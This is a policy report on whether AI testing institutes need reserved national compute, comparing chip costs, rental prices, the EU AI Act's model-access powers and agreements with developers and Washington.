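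Training makes the competition harder because a single project can occupy a large part of a machine for months. South Korea's SK Telecom trained its A.X K1 model for about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 H200 chips, according to CNAS. That is 1.8 million to 2.7 million chip-hours, enough for 130 to 190 rounds of the tests in the example. SK Telecom bought its own chips, but a similar project on Isambard-AI would take up a fifth of the machine or more for over two months.

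Testing uses little of the total capacity, so the problem is mostly getting enough chips at the same time. The 1,000 long attempts take 0.03% of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity, and a hundred such campaigns would take 3%. But finishing one campaign in about a day would require around 540 chips at once, or a tenth of the machine.

An operator can reserve nodes for a test. Supercomputers normally run jobs from a queue, and the scheduler starts each job when enough chips are free. Before a reservation, the scheduler doesn't start any job on the reserved nodes that might still be running when the test begins. If jobs can last 24 hours and the 540 chips sit idle for 12 hours on average, the operator loses 6,480 chip-hours, almost half as many as the test uses. The operator can reduce this loss by running short jobs that finish before the test.

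Pre-emption is faster because the scheduler immediately stops lower-priority jobs and gives their chips to the tester. A training run that saves its progress every hour loses at most an hour's work and can continue later, but a job that never saves has to start again. Users accept these interruptions more readily if they know the rules in advance.

Permanently reserving chips for AISI avoids both problems. Reserving 54 would take 1% of Isambard-AI and supply 473,000 chip-hours a year, enough for 34 rounds of testing like the one in the example. Other users could run interruptible jobs on the chips between tests. If AISI suddenly had more testing to do, it could reserve a larger block on top of its 54 chips.

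The Roadmap allows the government to redirect AIRR capacity quickly in a crisis, such as a public health threat or a security emergency. A routine model release would probably not qualify, even if testers had only a week to evaluate the model. The power might help after a serious incident, but AISI's dedicated track is a more useful guarantee for normal testing.

Sharing a machine with thousands of people also creates a security problem. McIntosh-Smith said people were using AI to find old flaws in supercomputer software, and that new ways of breaking in, which used to be very rare, were appearing almost weekly. An institute would need strong separation from other users before it put secret biology questions or a dangerous agent on such a machine. The Bristol centre is developing secure environments for sensitive work, but it has not announced one for AISI's most dangerous tests.

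Age is another problem. The H100 dates from 2022, and Isambard-AI's planned five-year service ends in 2030. DSIT warned in its July 2025 Roadmap that most of Britain's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. Dawn left the AIRR's Gateway route only 15 months after the AIRR opened.

For testers, the main drawback of older chips is their smaller memory. A new AMD MI355X has 288 gigabytes, three times as much as an Isambard-AI accelerator, so a single server with eight of them could hold Kimi K3. If open-weight models grew to ten times K3's size, a set-aside of 54 older chips could no longer load one.

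## Which losses would a national compute reserve cover?

A national compute reserve lets an institute keep testing open-weight models through a chip embargo or after a cloud company suspends its account. It doesn't help if a developer or its government withdraws a closed model, because the institute has no copy of that model to run.

The table applies to a reserve inside the country that has a domestic operator and chips set aside for testers. "Not needed" means the disruption doesn't stop this kind of test.

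| Disruption | Closed model through an API | Closed model inside the developer's premises | Closed weights in an outside facility | Open-weight model on the tester's machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips refused | Not needed: the developer's chips run the model | Not needed, for the same reason | Yes, until too many chips fail or new models outgrow them | Yes, within the same limits |
| Foreign cloud account suspended | Partly: the reserve can run the test environment but not the model | Not needed: the tests run on the developer's machines | Yes, if the reserve already holds the weights or the developer agrees to move them | Yes, if the institute has kept its own copy of the weights |
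| Cloud prices or queues rise sharply | Partly: the developer still sets the price and rate limit for the model | Not needed if the developer supplies the machines | Yes: the institute doesn't have to rent | Yes, if testers have priority |
| API access to a closed model withdrawn | No: only the developer has the weights | No: the developer or its government can shut the testers out too | Only for installed versions, while the institute can unlock them | Not needed: these tests don't use the API |
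| Dangerous open-weight model published suddenly | Does not apply: the new model is open | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes: the institute can download the model and start |

A reserve adds least to API testing, since a few ordinary servers can host the cyber range.

A national compute reserve could add more if developers placed closed weights in it. The Future Society argues that if a developer's weights already sit on European machines, adding a protected area for examiners there is a much smaller request than shipping the weights to a separate facility. The copy would still become outdated, and *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026) calls transferred weights "a depreciating asset" because the developer must agree again for each new version.

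Price rises are a weaker reason for a reserve than long waits. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports that the rent for an Nvidia B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour over six weeks in spring 2026. For 16 chips over a week, the bill would rise from about $6,200 to $13,300, which a testing institute can afford. But it may not find the chips at any price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes clusters as hard to rent. In June, CFi.CN's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a Chinese finance portal's summary of an unnamed research report, put the wait for 1,000 chips at 12 to 15 months. This evidence is weak, and an order for 16 chips might arrive sooner.

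### An open-weight model to test in a week

Suppose a developer publishes a model like Kimi K3, and ministers want to know within a week how well it can hack. The institute has to fit the model into memory and run it fast enough to meet that deadline.

K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Lambda. That is more than the earlier estimate of 1.4 terabytes because only part of the model uses the 4-bit format. vLLM is a widely used program for running models, and its launch guide, *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), recommends eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs. With the smaller B200, the minimum is 16.

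Older chips have less memory, so the institute needs more of them. Hyperstack used 32 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, because the software has to divide the model evenly and no smaller number that allowed this had enough memory. Isambard-AI's accelerators have 96 gigabytes each, and 16 of them fall just short of 1.56 terabytes. Divided the same way, K3 would need 32 of them, or 0.6% of the machine.

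To work out what speed it needs, the institute needs to know how many tokens the tests will use. AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models allowed each model at most 1.875 billion tokens for 350 short attempts and ten runs on a cyber range. The longer example from earlier, with 1,000 attempts, comes to 50 billion tokens.

SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens a second per chip, counting both the text the model reads and the text it writes. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* gives 4,579 for the GB200, which combines B200 accelerators with an ordinary processor. Lambda got only 1,492 tokens a second from 16 B200s together. The table assumes speed rises in proportion to the number of chips.

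| Machines | Tokens per second | AISI's set of tests | Longer example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s, SemiAnalysis' speed | 48,700 | 11 hours | 12 days |
| 16 B300s, SemiAnalysis' speed | 97,300 | 5 hours | 6 days |
| 16 GB200s, SemiAnalysis' speed | 73,300 | 7 hours | 8 days |
| 16 B200s, Lambda's speed | 1,490 | 15 days | 388 days |

The setups in the last two rows use similar accelerators, but one is 49 times faster. Part of the difference comes from the workload. Lambda used random text, which gives a cache little to reuse, while SemiAnalysis imitated a coding agent that repeatedly rereads its own history. A hacking agent behaves more like the coding agent. Chip connections and software tuning also matter.

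SemiAnalysis measured the B300's speed two to three weeks after Moonshot released the weights, so an institute probably couldn't match it in the first week. But even at a tenth of that speed, 16 B300s would finish AISI's set of tests in just over two days. A single range run would still take several hours, however many chips the institute had.

K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so by the earlier compute formula, AISI's tests would take about 1,080 chip-hours on Isambard-AI's older chips, or 34 hours on 32 chips. The longer example would need about 200 chips for six days, just under 4% of the machine.

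A guaranteed share of 16 new chips or 32 older ones is therefore enough for a first assessment, and it leaves several days to recover from mistakes. Before the model appears, the institute's staff need accounts on the machine, a working cyber range and practice in deploying the previous large model. They should compare some of the model's answers with those from another host before they trust a low score.

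Testers without their own copy of a model can get less precise results, as happened in the joint British and American assessment of K3. Because of the hosting restrictions, CAISI estimated K3's overall hacking ability from one benchmark, with a wider margin of error than for the other models. A reserve could have removed those restrictions only after Moonshot released the weights.

### A closed model that disappears

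A national compute reserve would not have covered the loss of access to Fable 5 after the June 2026 order against Anthropic. In the 18 days that the model was unavailable, Isambard-AI could have supplied about 2.35 million chip-hours, enough to run the 1,000 long attempts 169 times, but it couldn't have run any of them on Fable 5 without the weights.

More chips would not have helped Britain obtain the weights. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights has 2 to the power of 4 trillion possible settings, so nobody can find the right one by guessing. Training a new model with 10²⁶ operations would take Isambard-AI about a year and a half and would produce a different model. The institute could train an imitation on answers it had saved, but it would learn little about abilities it hadn't already recorded.

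Staff could still use the reserve to re-examine saved transcripts, improve the cyber range and test the closest open-weight model. If the developer had already installed its weights there, and the institute could unlock them without the developer's help, the institute could technically keep testing that version. However, Woodward and Rogoyski note that the June letter also required a licence for transfers within a country, so passing the weights to another domestic facility might have broken the order.

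### When the reserve exists but testing stops

Testers can lack usable machines for several reasons even when the country has plenty of chips. The simplest is that they don't have priority. If they wait a month for 32 chips, as an ordinary applicant to Isambard-AI might, a one-week assessment won't be finished until the fifth week.

A reserve run by a foreign operator can fail the same way a commercial cloud account can. Merchant gives two Australian examples. The government's GovAI platform runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, and Amazon will operate the country's A$2 billion Top Secret cloud, which is due in 2027. Australia has no alternative platform at that classification level. Both services may protect data well, but they offer little protection against an American order to the operator.

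Chips can also have enough memory to load a model but too little to test it properly. A Hugging Face user reported running K3 on 16 H200s, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. The weights left room for about 309,000 tokens of cached history. If each attempt carried 50,000 tokens of history on average, only six could run at once. With four to eight short requests at a time, the machine generated 30 to 44 tokens a second. If 2% of the tokens in AISI's tests were new, as in the earlier example of an agent, generating them at that rate would take ten to 14 days. Nvidia gives instructions for running K3 on 32 H200s, which would leave far more room for cached history.

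Software can fail even when the hardware is adequate. The same user first tried vLLM, which put 130 gigabytes of weights on each chip instead of the expected 98. Using 32 chips instead of 16 only reduced this to 127 gigabytes, probably because the program was copying a large part of the model to every chip. Another program, SGLang, loaded the same files correctly. Lambda warns that its B200 servers freeze on K3 unless staff change several settings. An institute therefore needs engineers who can diagnose such faults and at least two programs that can run its models.

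Unusual or old chips make this harder. When K3 launched, vLLM supported it on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations and AMD's MI355X. It didn't list Nvidia's older A100, the AMD chips in Australia's Setonix or the Intel chips in Britain's Dawn. A reserve built from these chips might have enough memory but still be unable to run the model in the first week after launch.

Hazardous work also needs a secure area. vLLM's recommended command for K3 allows code supplied with the model to run on the server, so staff should inspect that code before using the server for secret biology questions. They also have to bring every software fix into an isolated cluster by hand. If the institute has never practised this, a fault that takes an hour to fix on an ordinary server could use up a day of the week.

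### What a testing reserve costs

For a small cluster of current chips, the machines may cost less than the people who run them. IntuitionLabs cites estimates of about $5 million to buy a rack of 72 GB300s (Nvidia's version of the B300 with a built-in processor) and $5.7 million to buy and install it. Running it costs $240,000 to $410,000 a year. These figures are rough, since another estimate it cites puts the purchase price at $3 million to $4 million.

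At $5.7 million for 72 chips, each installed chip costs about $79,000. Sixteen would cost about $1.27 million at that price, though a small cluster would probably cost somewhat more per chip. Replacing them every four years would cost about $317,000 a year, and their share of the running costs would raise this to between $370,000 and $410,000. Three engineers at an assumed $200,000 each would add $600,000 a year. The total of about $1 million a year is a little over 1% of AISI's budget, but about 10% of the American centre's reported budget.

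Renting now costs much more than in the earlier comparison, which used $2.50 an hour for an H100. According to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, the cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price to $4.50 from 1 October 2026 and its B300 price to $9.50. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 on 28 November. Prices vary widely between providers. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $5.45 for the newest group of chips, though some of those chips are much cheaper than a B300.

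An institute can also pay for guaranteed capacity. Amazon sells prepaid blocks at $5.97 per H100-hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). That is a third more than Nebius's ordinary price. In the table, the same premium brings the B300 to about $12.60 an hour.

| Sixteen B300-class chips | Yearly cost, without staff |
|---|---|
| Own them and replace them every four years | $370,000 to $410,000 |
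| Rent them all year at $9.50 an hour | $1.33 million |
| Rent them for ten weeks at $9.50 an hour, if available | $255,000 |
| Guarantee ten weeks at $12.60 an hour | $339,000 |

At $9.50 an hour, owning becomes cheaper than renting after about 15 weeks of use a year. An institute that tests a few models a year should rent, and one that also trains staff and does research on its machines should probably own them. A long rental contract could narrow the cost difference, since CNA's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that Nebius offers discounts to customers who reserve large clusters for several months.

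A contract moves the risk of ageing chips to the provider. The institute needs the right to call up chips at a few days' notice, because a block booked for March can't be used to test a model published in May. That right would probably cost more than a fixed block, since the provider has to keep chips free or interrupt other customers. The contract should name the operator and specify memory as well as the number of chips, because 16 H100s don't have enough memory to hold K3.

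A mixed arrangement may suit a busy institute best. It could own 16 chips for secret work and routine tests, and contract for a few hundred more in busy weeks.

### Is it worth having?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue for independence. They advise countries to keep lawfully obtained weights and the machines to run them, because access to open-weight models could also become political. In July 2026, two groups of companies protested after reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta were among those that signed a joint statement. Such a rule might force American cloud companies to stop hosting K3, but an institute with the weights and 16 chips could keep running it.

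Secrecy is a stronger reason for most institutes, because it matters even when relations with Washington are good. The Future Society reports the argument that sensitive work on foreign machines is exposed to interference, espionage and theft. It adds that domestic machines help only with the right ownership and security. Tests that alter a model's weights raise the same concern. An institute can use a rented server to fine-tune away an open-weight model's safeguards, but the altered model is then stored on the provider's disks.

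A cluster also gives staff regular practice running large models, which is how they learn to solve ordinary engineering problems like the failures with K3. An institute that only sends requests to an API gets little of this practice.

Merchant, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the best case against ownership in her report on Australia. She argues that a country running its own machines only trades dependence on an American cloud company for dependence on an American chip supplier, and loses the cloud's lower costs. In her view, the dependence on chips remains even if the country builds only a small system for sensitive work. She recommends that Australia negotiate access to frontier models and accept that American companies will provide most of its computing.

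Merchant's argument is convincing for a whole economy's computing but less so for a testing cluster. A cloud company can stop a test within minutes, whereas an institute that is refused new chips can keep testing on its existing ones for years if it has a few spares. Merchant also accepts that sensitive work needs secure machines inside the country, although she expects American companies to provide them.

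Idle machines are expensive. If the institute used the 16 chips to test models for only five weeks a year, each week would cost about $75,000 to $80,000, three times the price of renting. It could offset some of this by letting researchers use the chips between tests and by reselling old chips, which are holding their value unusually well. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that found rental prices 9% to 143% above what ordinary depreciation over six years would predict. Those prices could fall quickly if the shortage ended.

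An institute could hire about two more specialists for the yearly cost of 16 chips, and a biologist who can judge a virus protocol may be worth more than faster tests. This is a good reason not to buy chips if the institute already rents easily and has no secret test questions. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token range run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 at the developer's advertised prices, a rate at which 1.875 billion tokens would cost less than $900.

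### Testing is much smaller than training

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a 100,000-chip training cluster would have a capital cost of $3 billion to $5 billion and need 130 to 180 megawatts of power. It would cost at least 2,300 times as much as the 16-chip testing cluster, which would draw less than 30 kilowatts at the same power per chip.

Training and testing costs also grow differently. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a country trying to keep up for four years would have to raise its spending about 150-fold. A testing institute needs more memory when open-weight models grow and more speed when its tests get longer, but it doesn't have to repeat the training.

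Governments that justify a national machine partly on safety grounds should therefore say how many of its chips are for testers. Merchant discusses a proposal to spend A$4.5 billion to A$5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories" in Australia. She expects the models they produced to lag behind the frontier. One per cent of that, at least A$45 million, would pay for the 16-chip cluster and its three engineers for decades.

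## What can protect testing where a reserve cannot?

To test a closed model, a country needs the developer to grant access and the developer's government to allow it, so more chips would not have let Britain test Fable 5 in June 2026. Governments have tried to secure both through laws, agreements and joint testing. Several researchers also suggest bargaining with something American companies or the American government wants.

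### The European right to test

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act gives the AI Office the right to evaluate a general-purpose model (one usable for many different tasks) if the developer's documents aren't enough to show that it complies with the Act. The Office can also investigate a model that may pose "systemic risks", such as helping someone build a biological weapon, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and any request for access must give reasons and a deadline.

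*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the European Commission can demand, and much of that list addresses the usual problems with testing through an API.

| Problem for testers | What the Commission can require |
|---|---|
| The rate limit is too low | A minimum speed and throughput |
| The developer records the test questions | No logging of the Commission's access |
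| Technical restrictions get in the way | Access without anything that materially impedes the evaluation |
| Testers see only the model's answers | Source code, weights, or the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs |
| Employees can see more than testers | Any level of access that employees have |

For example, the 1,000 long attempts described earlier would need about 5 million tokens a minute to finish within a week. The Commission could write that rate into its decision, and the model would run on the developer's machines. The AI Office would need only ordinary servers for the test environment.

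This is useful because the Office may have little computing power of its own. *Compute for Good*, a 2024 report, recommended giving it a discretionary compute fund for evaluating frontier systems. The Commission does not appear to have published how much computing power the Office has now. If the Office demanded a model's weights, it would also need a secure cluster to run them on.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for refusing access. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of €600 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there appears to be an infringement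 and a risk of serious damage.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it may struggle to find independent ones because the best-qualified evaluators often have recent ties to AI developers. It has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. Apollo, METR and Transluce all agreed to work inside OpenAI in November 2026, though such an agreement doesn't automatically disqualify them.

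### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, published in 2025, commits signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, except where a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or where they cannot find a qualified evaluator. It also says that evaluation teams need enough computing power for long runs and repeats. This addresses the problem of small token budgets, although "enough" is open to interpretation.

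The Code does not give a foreign government institute the right to be chosen as the evaluator. Meta refused to sign it, according to *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian tportal article based on Politico's reporting.

The AI Office is still working out how much access outside evaluators should get. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, the office invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations like those OpenAI has agreed to. The questions include how long evaluators should stay, when a developer may redact their findings and how to settle disputes over access. Hungary has proposed going further by putting the EU's own safety teams inside the developers.

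Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access is necessary but not sufficient. Developers decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and the Act doesn't require them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices. Her criticism applies more to checking whether a developer followed its own safety process than to measuring whether a model can break into a network, for which the AI Office can use its own test and set its own standard.

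### Has the Commission used its power?

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had used Article 92. It had started by sending formal written requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

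In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from The Future Society and other groups that urged EU leaders to follow up these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The letter also called for more capacity to check developers' claims about their computing use and test results.

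The Office's team is small for this job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff, while tportal puts it at 37. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (AP, 2026) reports an expansion of 38 people, which may be another count of the same team. The unit had trouble hiring and had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. It has scientific help from a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times).

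A formal evaluation may also be too slow to use in the last week or two before a launch. The AI Board met on 18 November and doesn't expect to meet again until early March. The Office can probably consult the Board's members between meetings, but it would still have to write a reasoned request and give the developer time to respond. A standing arrangement covering every new model would work better than a separate legal request for each one.

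Even an unused power can make developers more willing to cooperate. In May 2026, before the power took effect, the Commission relied entirely on companies to offer access. OpenAI had volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic offered access in June, two months before it could be fined for refusing. The approaching deadline may have helped, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

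### Would it prevail over an American order?

Suppose the Commission demands access to a model and the US Commerce Department forbids the developer from providing it. The EU regulation's rules on access make no exception for orders from foreign governments, so the developer would have to break either European or American law.

An American company would probably obey the American government over the European Commission. A €600 million fine and the loss of the European market would be painful, but American export law allows prison sentences of up to 20 years for wilful violations. The company's headquarters, most of its staff and usually its weights are also within reach of American authorities. The Commission could punish the company but couldn't make it hand over the model.

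The power would be more useful against an informal American request, like the one reported in September, because a binding demand from the Commission would give the company a strong reason to refuse the American request. However, the AI Act applies to models that developers place on the European market, so a developer could argue that the Commission has no authority over a model available only to approved American partners.

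Hosting the model in Europe would help somewhat. The Commission can demand access to the infrastructure that runs a model, and European authorities can enter a data centre in Frankfurt more easily than one in Virginia. But the operator may hold the encryption keys elsewhere. Merchant similarly argues that, for American-run data centres in Australia, local law gives the government some means to resist American instructions but no guarantee that it would win.

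The Commission might also hesitate, for political reasons, to use its power in the kind of dispute where testers need it. The Future Society notes that Washington answered European action against American technology companies with threats of tariffs and trade retaliation. European dependence on American models gives Washington another threat to make.

### Agreements with developers and with Washington

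Britain has relied on cooperation instead. In April 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. Later that year, according to AISI, they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI also signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025.

The British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Merchant considers these stronger than Australia's one agreement, which is with Anthropic, because each commits the developer to making AI available within government. But they only partly cover the supply of models to secure government systems. Such memoranda are usually statements of intent, so a government can't normally sue a company for breaking one.

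The disputes of 2026 showed the limits of these arrangements. The British-American agreement on sharing access didn't lead to an exemption for AISI in June, and Anthropic's memorandum didn't ensure that AISI received Mythos 5.1 before launch. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before release, though, and access improved again after ministers negotiated with Washington. Good relations seem to help a government regain access, but they haven't prevented interruptions.

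Agreements between governments can be just as fragile. The American government tied its technology deal with Britain to progress in unrelated trade talks, which gave it a way to suspend the deal. Merchant argues that Australia should insist on a separate agreement exempting it from American export controls on frontier models. AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, provides a precedent. Under it, the American government certified that Australia's export controls were comparable to its own, which allows licence-free defence trade between them.

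An exemption in American export rules would be firmer than a ministerial promise, because the developer could rely on it without applying for a licence. But the American government could still change the rules within days, as it did with its chip controls in November 2026.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access ends. For testing, the agreement should also specify how many days before launch the institute gets the model, which versions it gets and how fast it can use them.

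An exemption for testers could be very narrow, perhaps letting 30 named staff keep using a model while the department blocks everyone else abroad. The June letter exempting "trusted partners" shows that the department can write exceptions for particular organisations. The department would find one institute much easier to supervise than millions of customers, and the institute might help establish whether the restriction was needed.

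The strongest objection to an assurance is that the American government could ignore it when it most wanted to restrict a model. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. But testing has no equivalent to Galileo, because a British or European model can't show what an American one will do. An imperfect assurance is therefore still worth having, especially since it requires so little.

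### Joint tests and shared machines

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together ten governments' testing bodies. Its first joint exercise, in November 2024, used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. The exercise in ten languages described earlier also used open-weight models, so members could run the tests on their own machines or rented ones without asking the developers. In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information.

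Anthropic and OpenAI had to provide access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 for the joint British and American tests. Joint testing of a closed model doesn't reduce the need for permission, and may increase it because the developer has to admit testers from several countries. The network isn't known to have its own testing machine.

Joint tests can still produce better evidence. If a model completes a cyber range in 30% of attempts, a single attempt will probably miss the ability. If ten institutes each make one attempt and share the results, the chance that all of them miss it falls below 3%. To combine their results properly, they have to use the same range, token budget and model version.

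A shared cluster for open-weight models would be cheap. The 16 chips and three engineers in the earlier example cost about $1 million a year, or $100,000 per member if ten shared it. Sharing it would also be easier than sharing a general supercomputer, because members would often want to test the same new model and could send their questions to a single copy. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the EU's EuroHPC partnership as an example of how small countries can pool resources.

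The other members would depend on the host country, though. It could cut them off, and its staff might see their secret questions. Members could keep the most sensitive questions on small clusters at home and use the shared machine for everything else.

A country can also accept another government's results. This costs almost nothing and is often sensible, since repeating every biology test in ten countries would waste experts' time. But the results may miss local risks, and the other government may keep the most important findings secret.

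A better arrangement would let one institute run another's tests. If AISI couldn't access a model, it could send a cyber range to the American centre and ask for the full transcripts. The American centre would see the test, so AISI might hold back its most secret questions. This would require a good deal of trust, but AISI would learn much more from the transcripts than from a summary.

None of these arrangements protects a group of countries that all depend on American developers from losing access at once. The June order covered every foreign person, so it would have stopped British, Japanese and Canadian testers on the same day.

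### Can Europe trade data centres for access?

American developers need data centre sites with electricity, and some European researchers want Europe to offer these sites in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. The most ambitious proposals would raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing power to 15%, from about 5% for the EU now. The Future Society estimates that this would require more than 50 gigawatts of capacity.

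Testing needs very little of the 50 gigawatts. At the same power per chip as the training cluster in the previous section, 50 gigawatts could run about 28 million to 38 million chips, while The Future Society estimated that examining closed models securely would take chips numbering in the low hundreds at most. The case for building millions more depends on whether they would persuade a developer to provide its models, or on economic benefits unrelated to testing.

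The Future Society doesn't take a side on the buildout, but it says a decisive question is whether computing power can be turned into leverage. Developers that had spent billions on European sites would have a reason to keep European governments happy. They might also lobby Washington against restrictions that put those sites at risk. But much of the technology would remain American, and foreign involvement could deepen the dependence that Europe wants to reduce.

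There are good reasons to doubt that the trade would work. A developer can promise only what American law allows, however much it needs the electricity. European countries also compete for investment, so a company that disliked France's terms could ask Spain for better ones. And if Europe carried out a threat to shut down a data centre after the developer withdrew a model, the shutdown could hurt European businesses that use the centre.

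A bargain that demands much less than a general guarantee of access looks more realistic. When a developer builds a data centre for its own models in Europe, the host government could ask for the kind of protected testing area described earlier. Hardware checks and records of the model's internal calculations could confirm that an answer came from the promised model and settings, so the institute would no longer have to take the developer's word for it. These checks would add roughly 1% to the computation. The developer could still withhold its next model.

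### Managed dependence

In a report for the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, Merchant argues that Australia should accept its dependence on American AI and negotiate better terms through agreements with the American government, the leading developers and the cloud companies. She reasons that Australia can't afford to build frontier models, and that weaker ones would be of little use against rivals with access to the best.

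Australia would need something to offer in return. Merchant looks for assets that the American AI industry needs and can't easily replace or buy elsewhere. One is gallium, a metal used in chips. China produces about 98% of the world's supply. She projects that Australia could supply 32% of the refined gallium produced outside China by 2028–29, or 55% with a second plant. Other possibilities are sites for training American models and expertise in testing them for national security risks.

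She doesn't recommend threatening to withhold any of these. Australia is valuable to the United States partly because it is a reliable ally, and a threat would undermine that. She hopes closer cooperation would make it politically damaging for Washington to cut Australia off.

She applies the same logic to Australia's AI Safety Institute, which has A$7.5 million a year, while its British counterpart has about A$132 million. She wants the Australian institute to focus on national security evaluations. Australia could draw on its signals intelligence agency's cyber expertise and on the Five Eyes, its intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. General testing would duplicate work that larger institutes already do.

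Britain's experience is the best evidence against this strategy. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes and AUKUS, and AISI is larger and more established than Australia's institute is likely to become soon. Yet AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 when it was released. Merchant published her report on 20 August, before this happened. Britain's access later improved, which gives her argument some support, because close ties may have helped ministers negotiate. But an ally with about 6% of Britain's testing budget can't count on better treatment just because its testers are useful.

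A narrow remit is still sensible for an institute with so little money. The 16-chip cluster and three engineers would take up roughly a fifth of the Australian institute's budget, leaving too little for expert teams in every field. But an institute designed around what Washington wants might neglect risks that matter mainly at home, such as scams aimed at Australians. Merchant also proposes that Australia lead joint Five Eyes tests of the hacking abilities of open-weight models. This is the safest part of her plan, because the partners could keep testing downloaded models even if the United States withdrew access to its closed ones.

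### A layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several protections at once, so that a country has others to rely on if one fails. They want governments to negotiate access, run models on domestic machines, keep copies of open-weight models and share computing power with their neighbours. They also recommend investment in skilled people and ordinary cyber security. They estimate that domestic machines for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that testing and the training of skilled staff would cost tens of millions a year.

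One proposal is for essential services to have at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different countries that produce frontier models, with an open-weight model as a backup, and to practise switching between them. A hospital that loses its American model could then switch to a somewhat weaker one and keep working.

The strategy works less well for testing closed models, because testers can't substitute one model for another. Negotiated access is the only one of these protections that covers closed models, and it can fail in the same ways as other agreements.

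Woodward and Rogoyski respond to the objection that restrictions on AI will fail anyway, as American controls on encryption did in the 1990s. They reply that even controls that eventually fail can shut a country out for months or years, which is a long time when models improve so quickly. They also doubt that the June order was a one-off, because they expect governments to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. The request reported in September supports that expectation.

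Their advice on ordinary cyber security would help even if every attempt to obtain access failed. The AI-assisted attacks they reviewed mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. A government doesn't need to test a new model to know that hospitals should fix these. They argue that a country with little money would almost certainly get more protection today from fixing such weaknesses than from training its own model.
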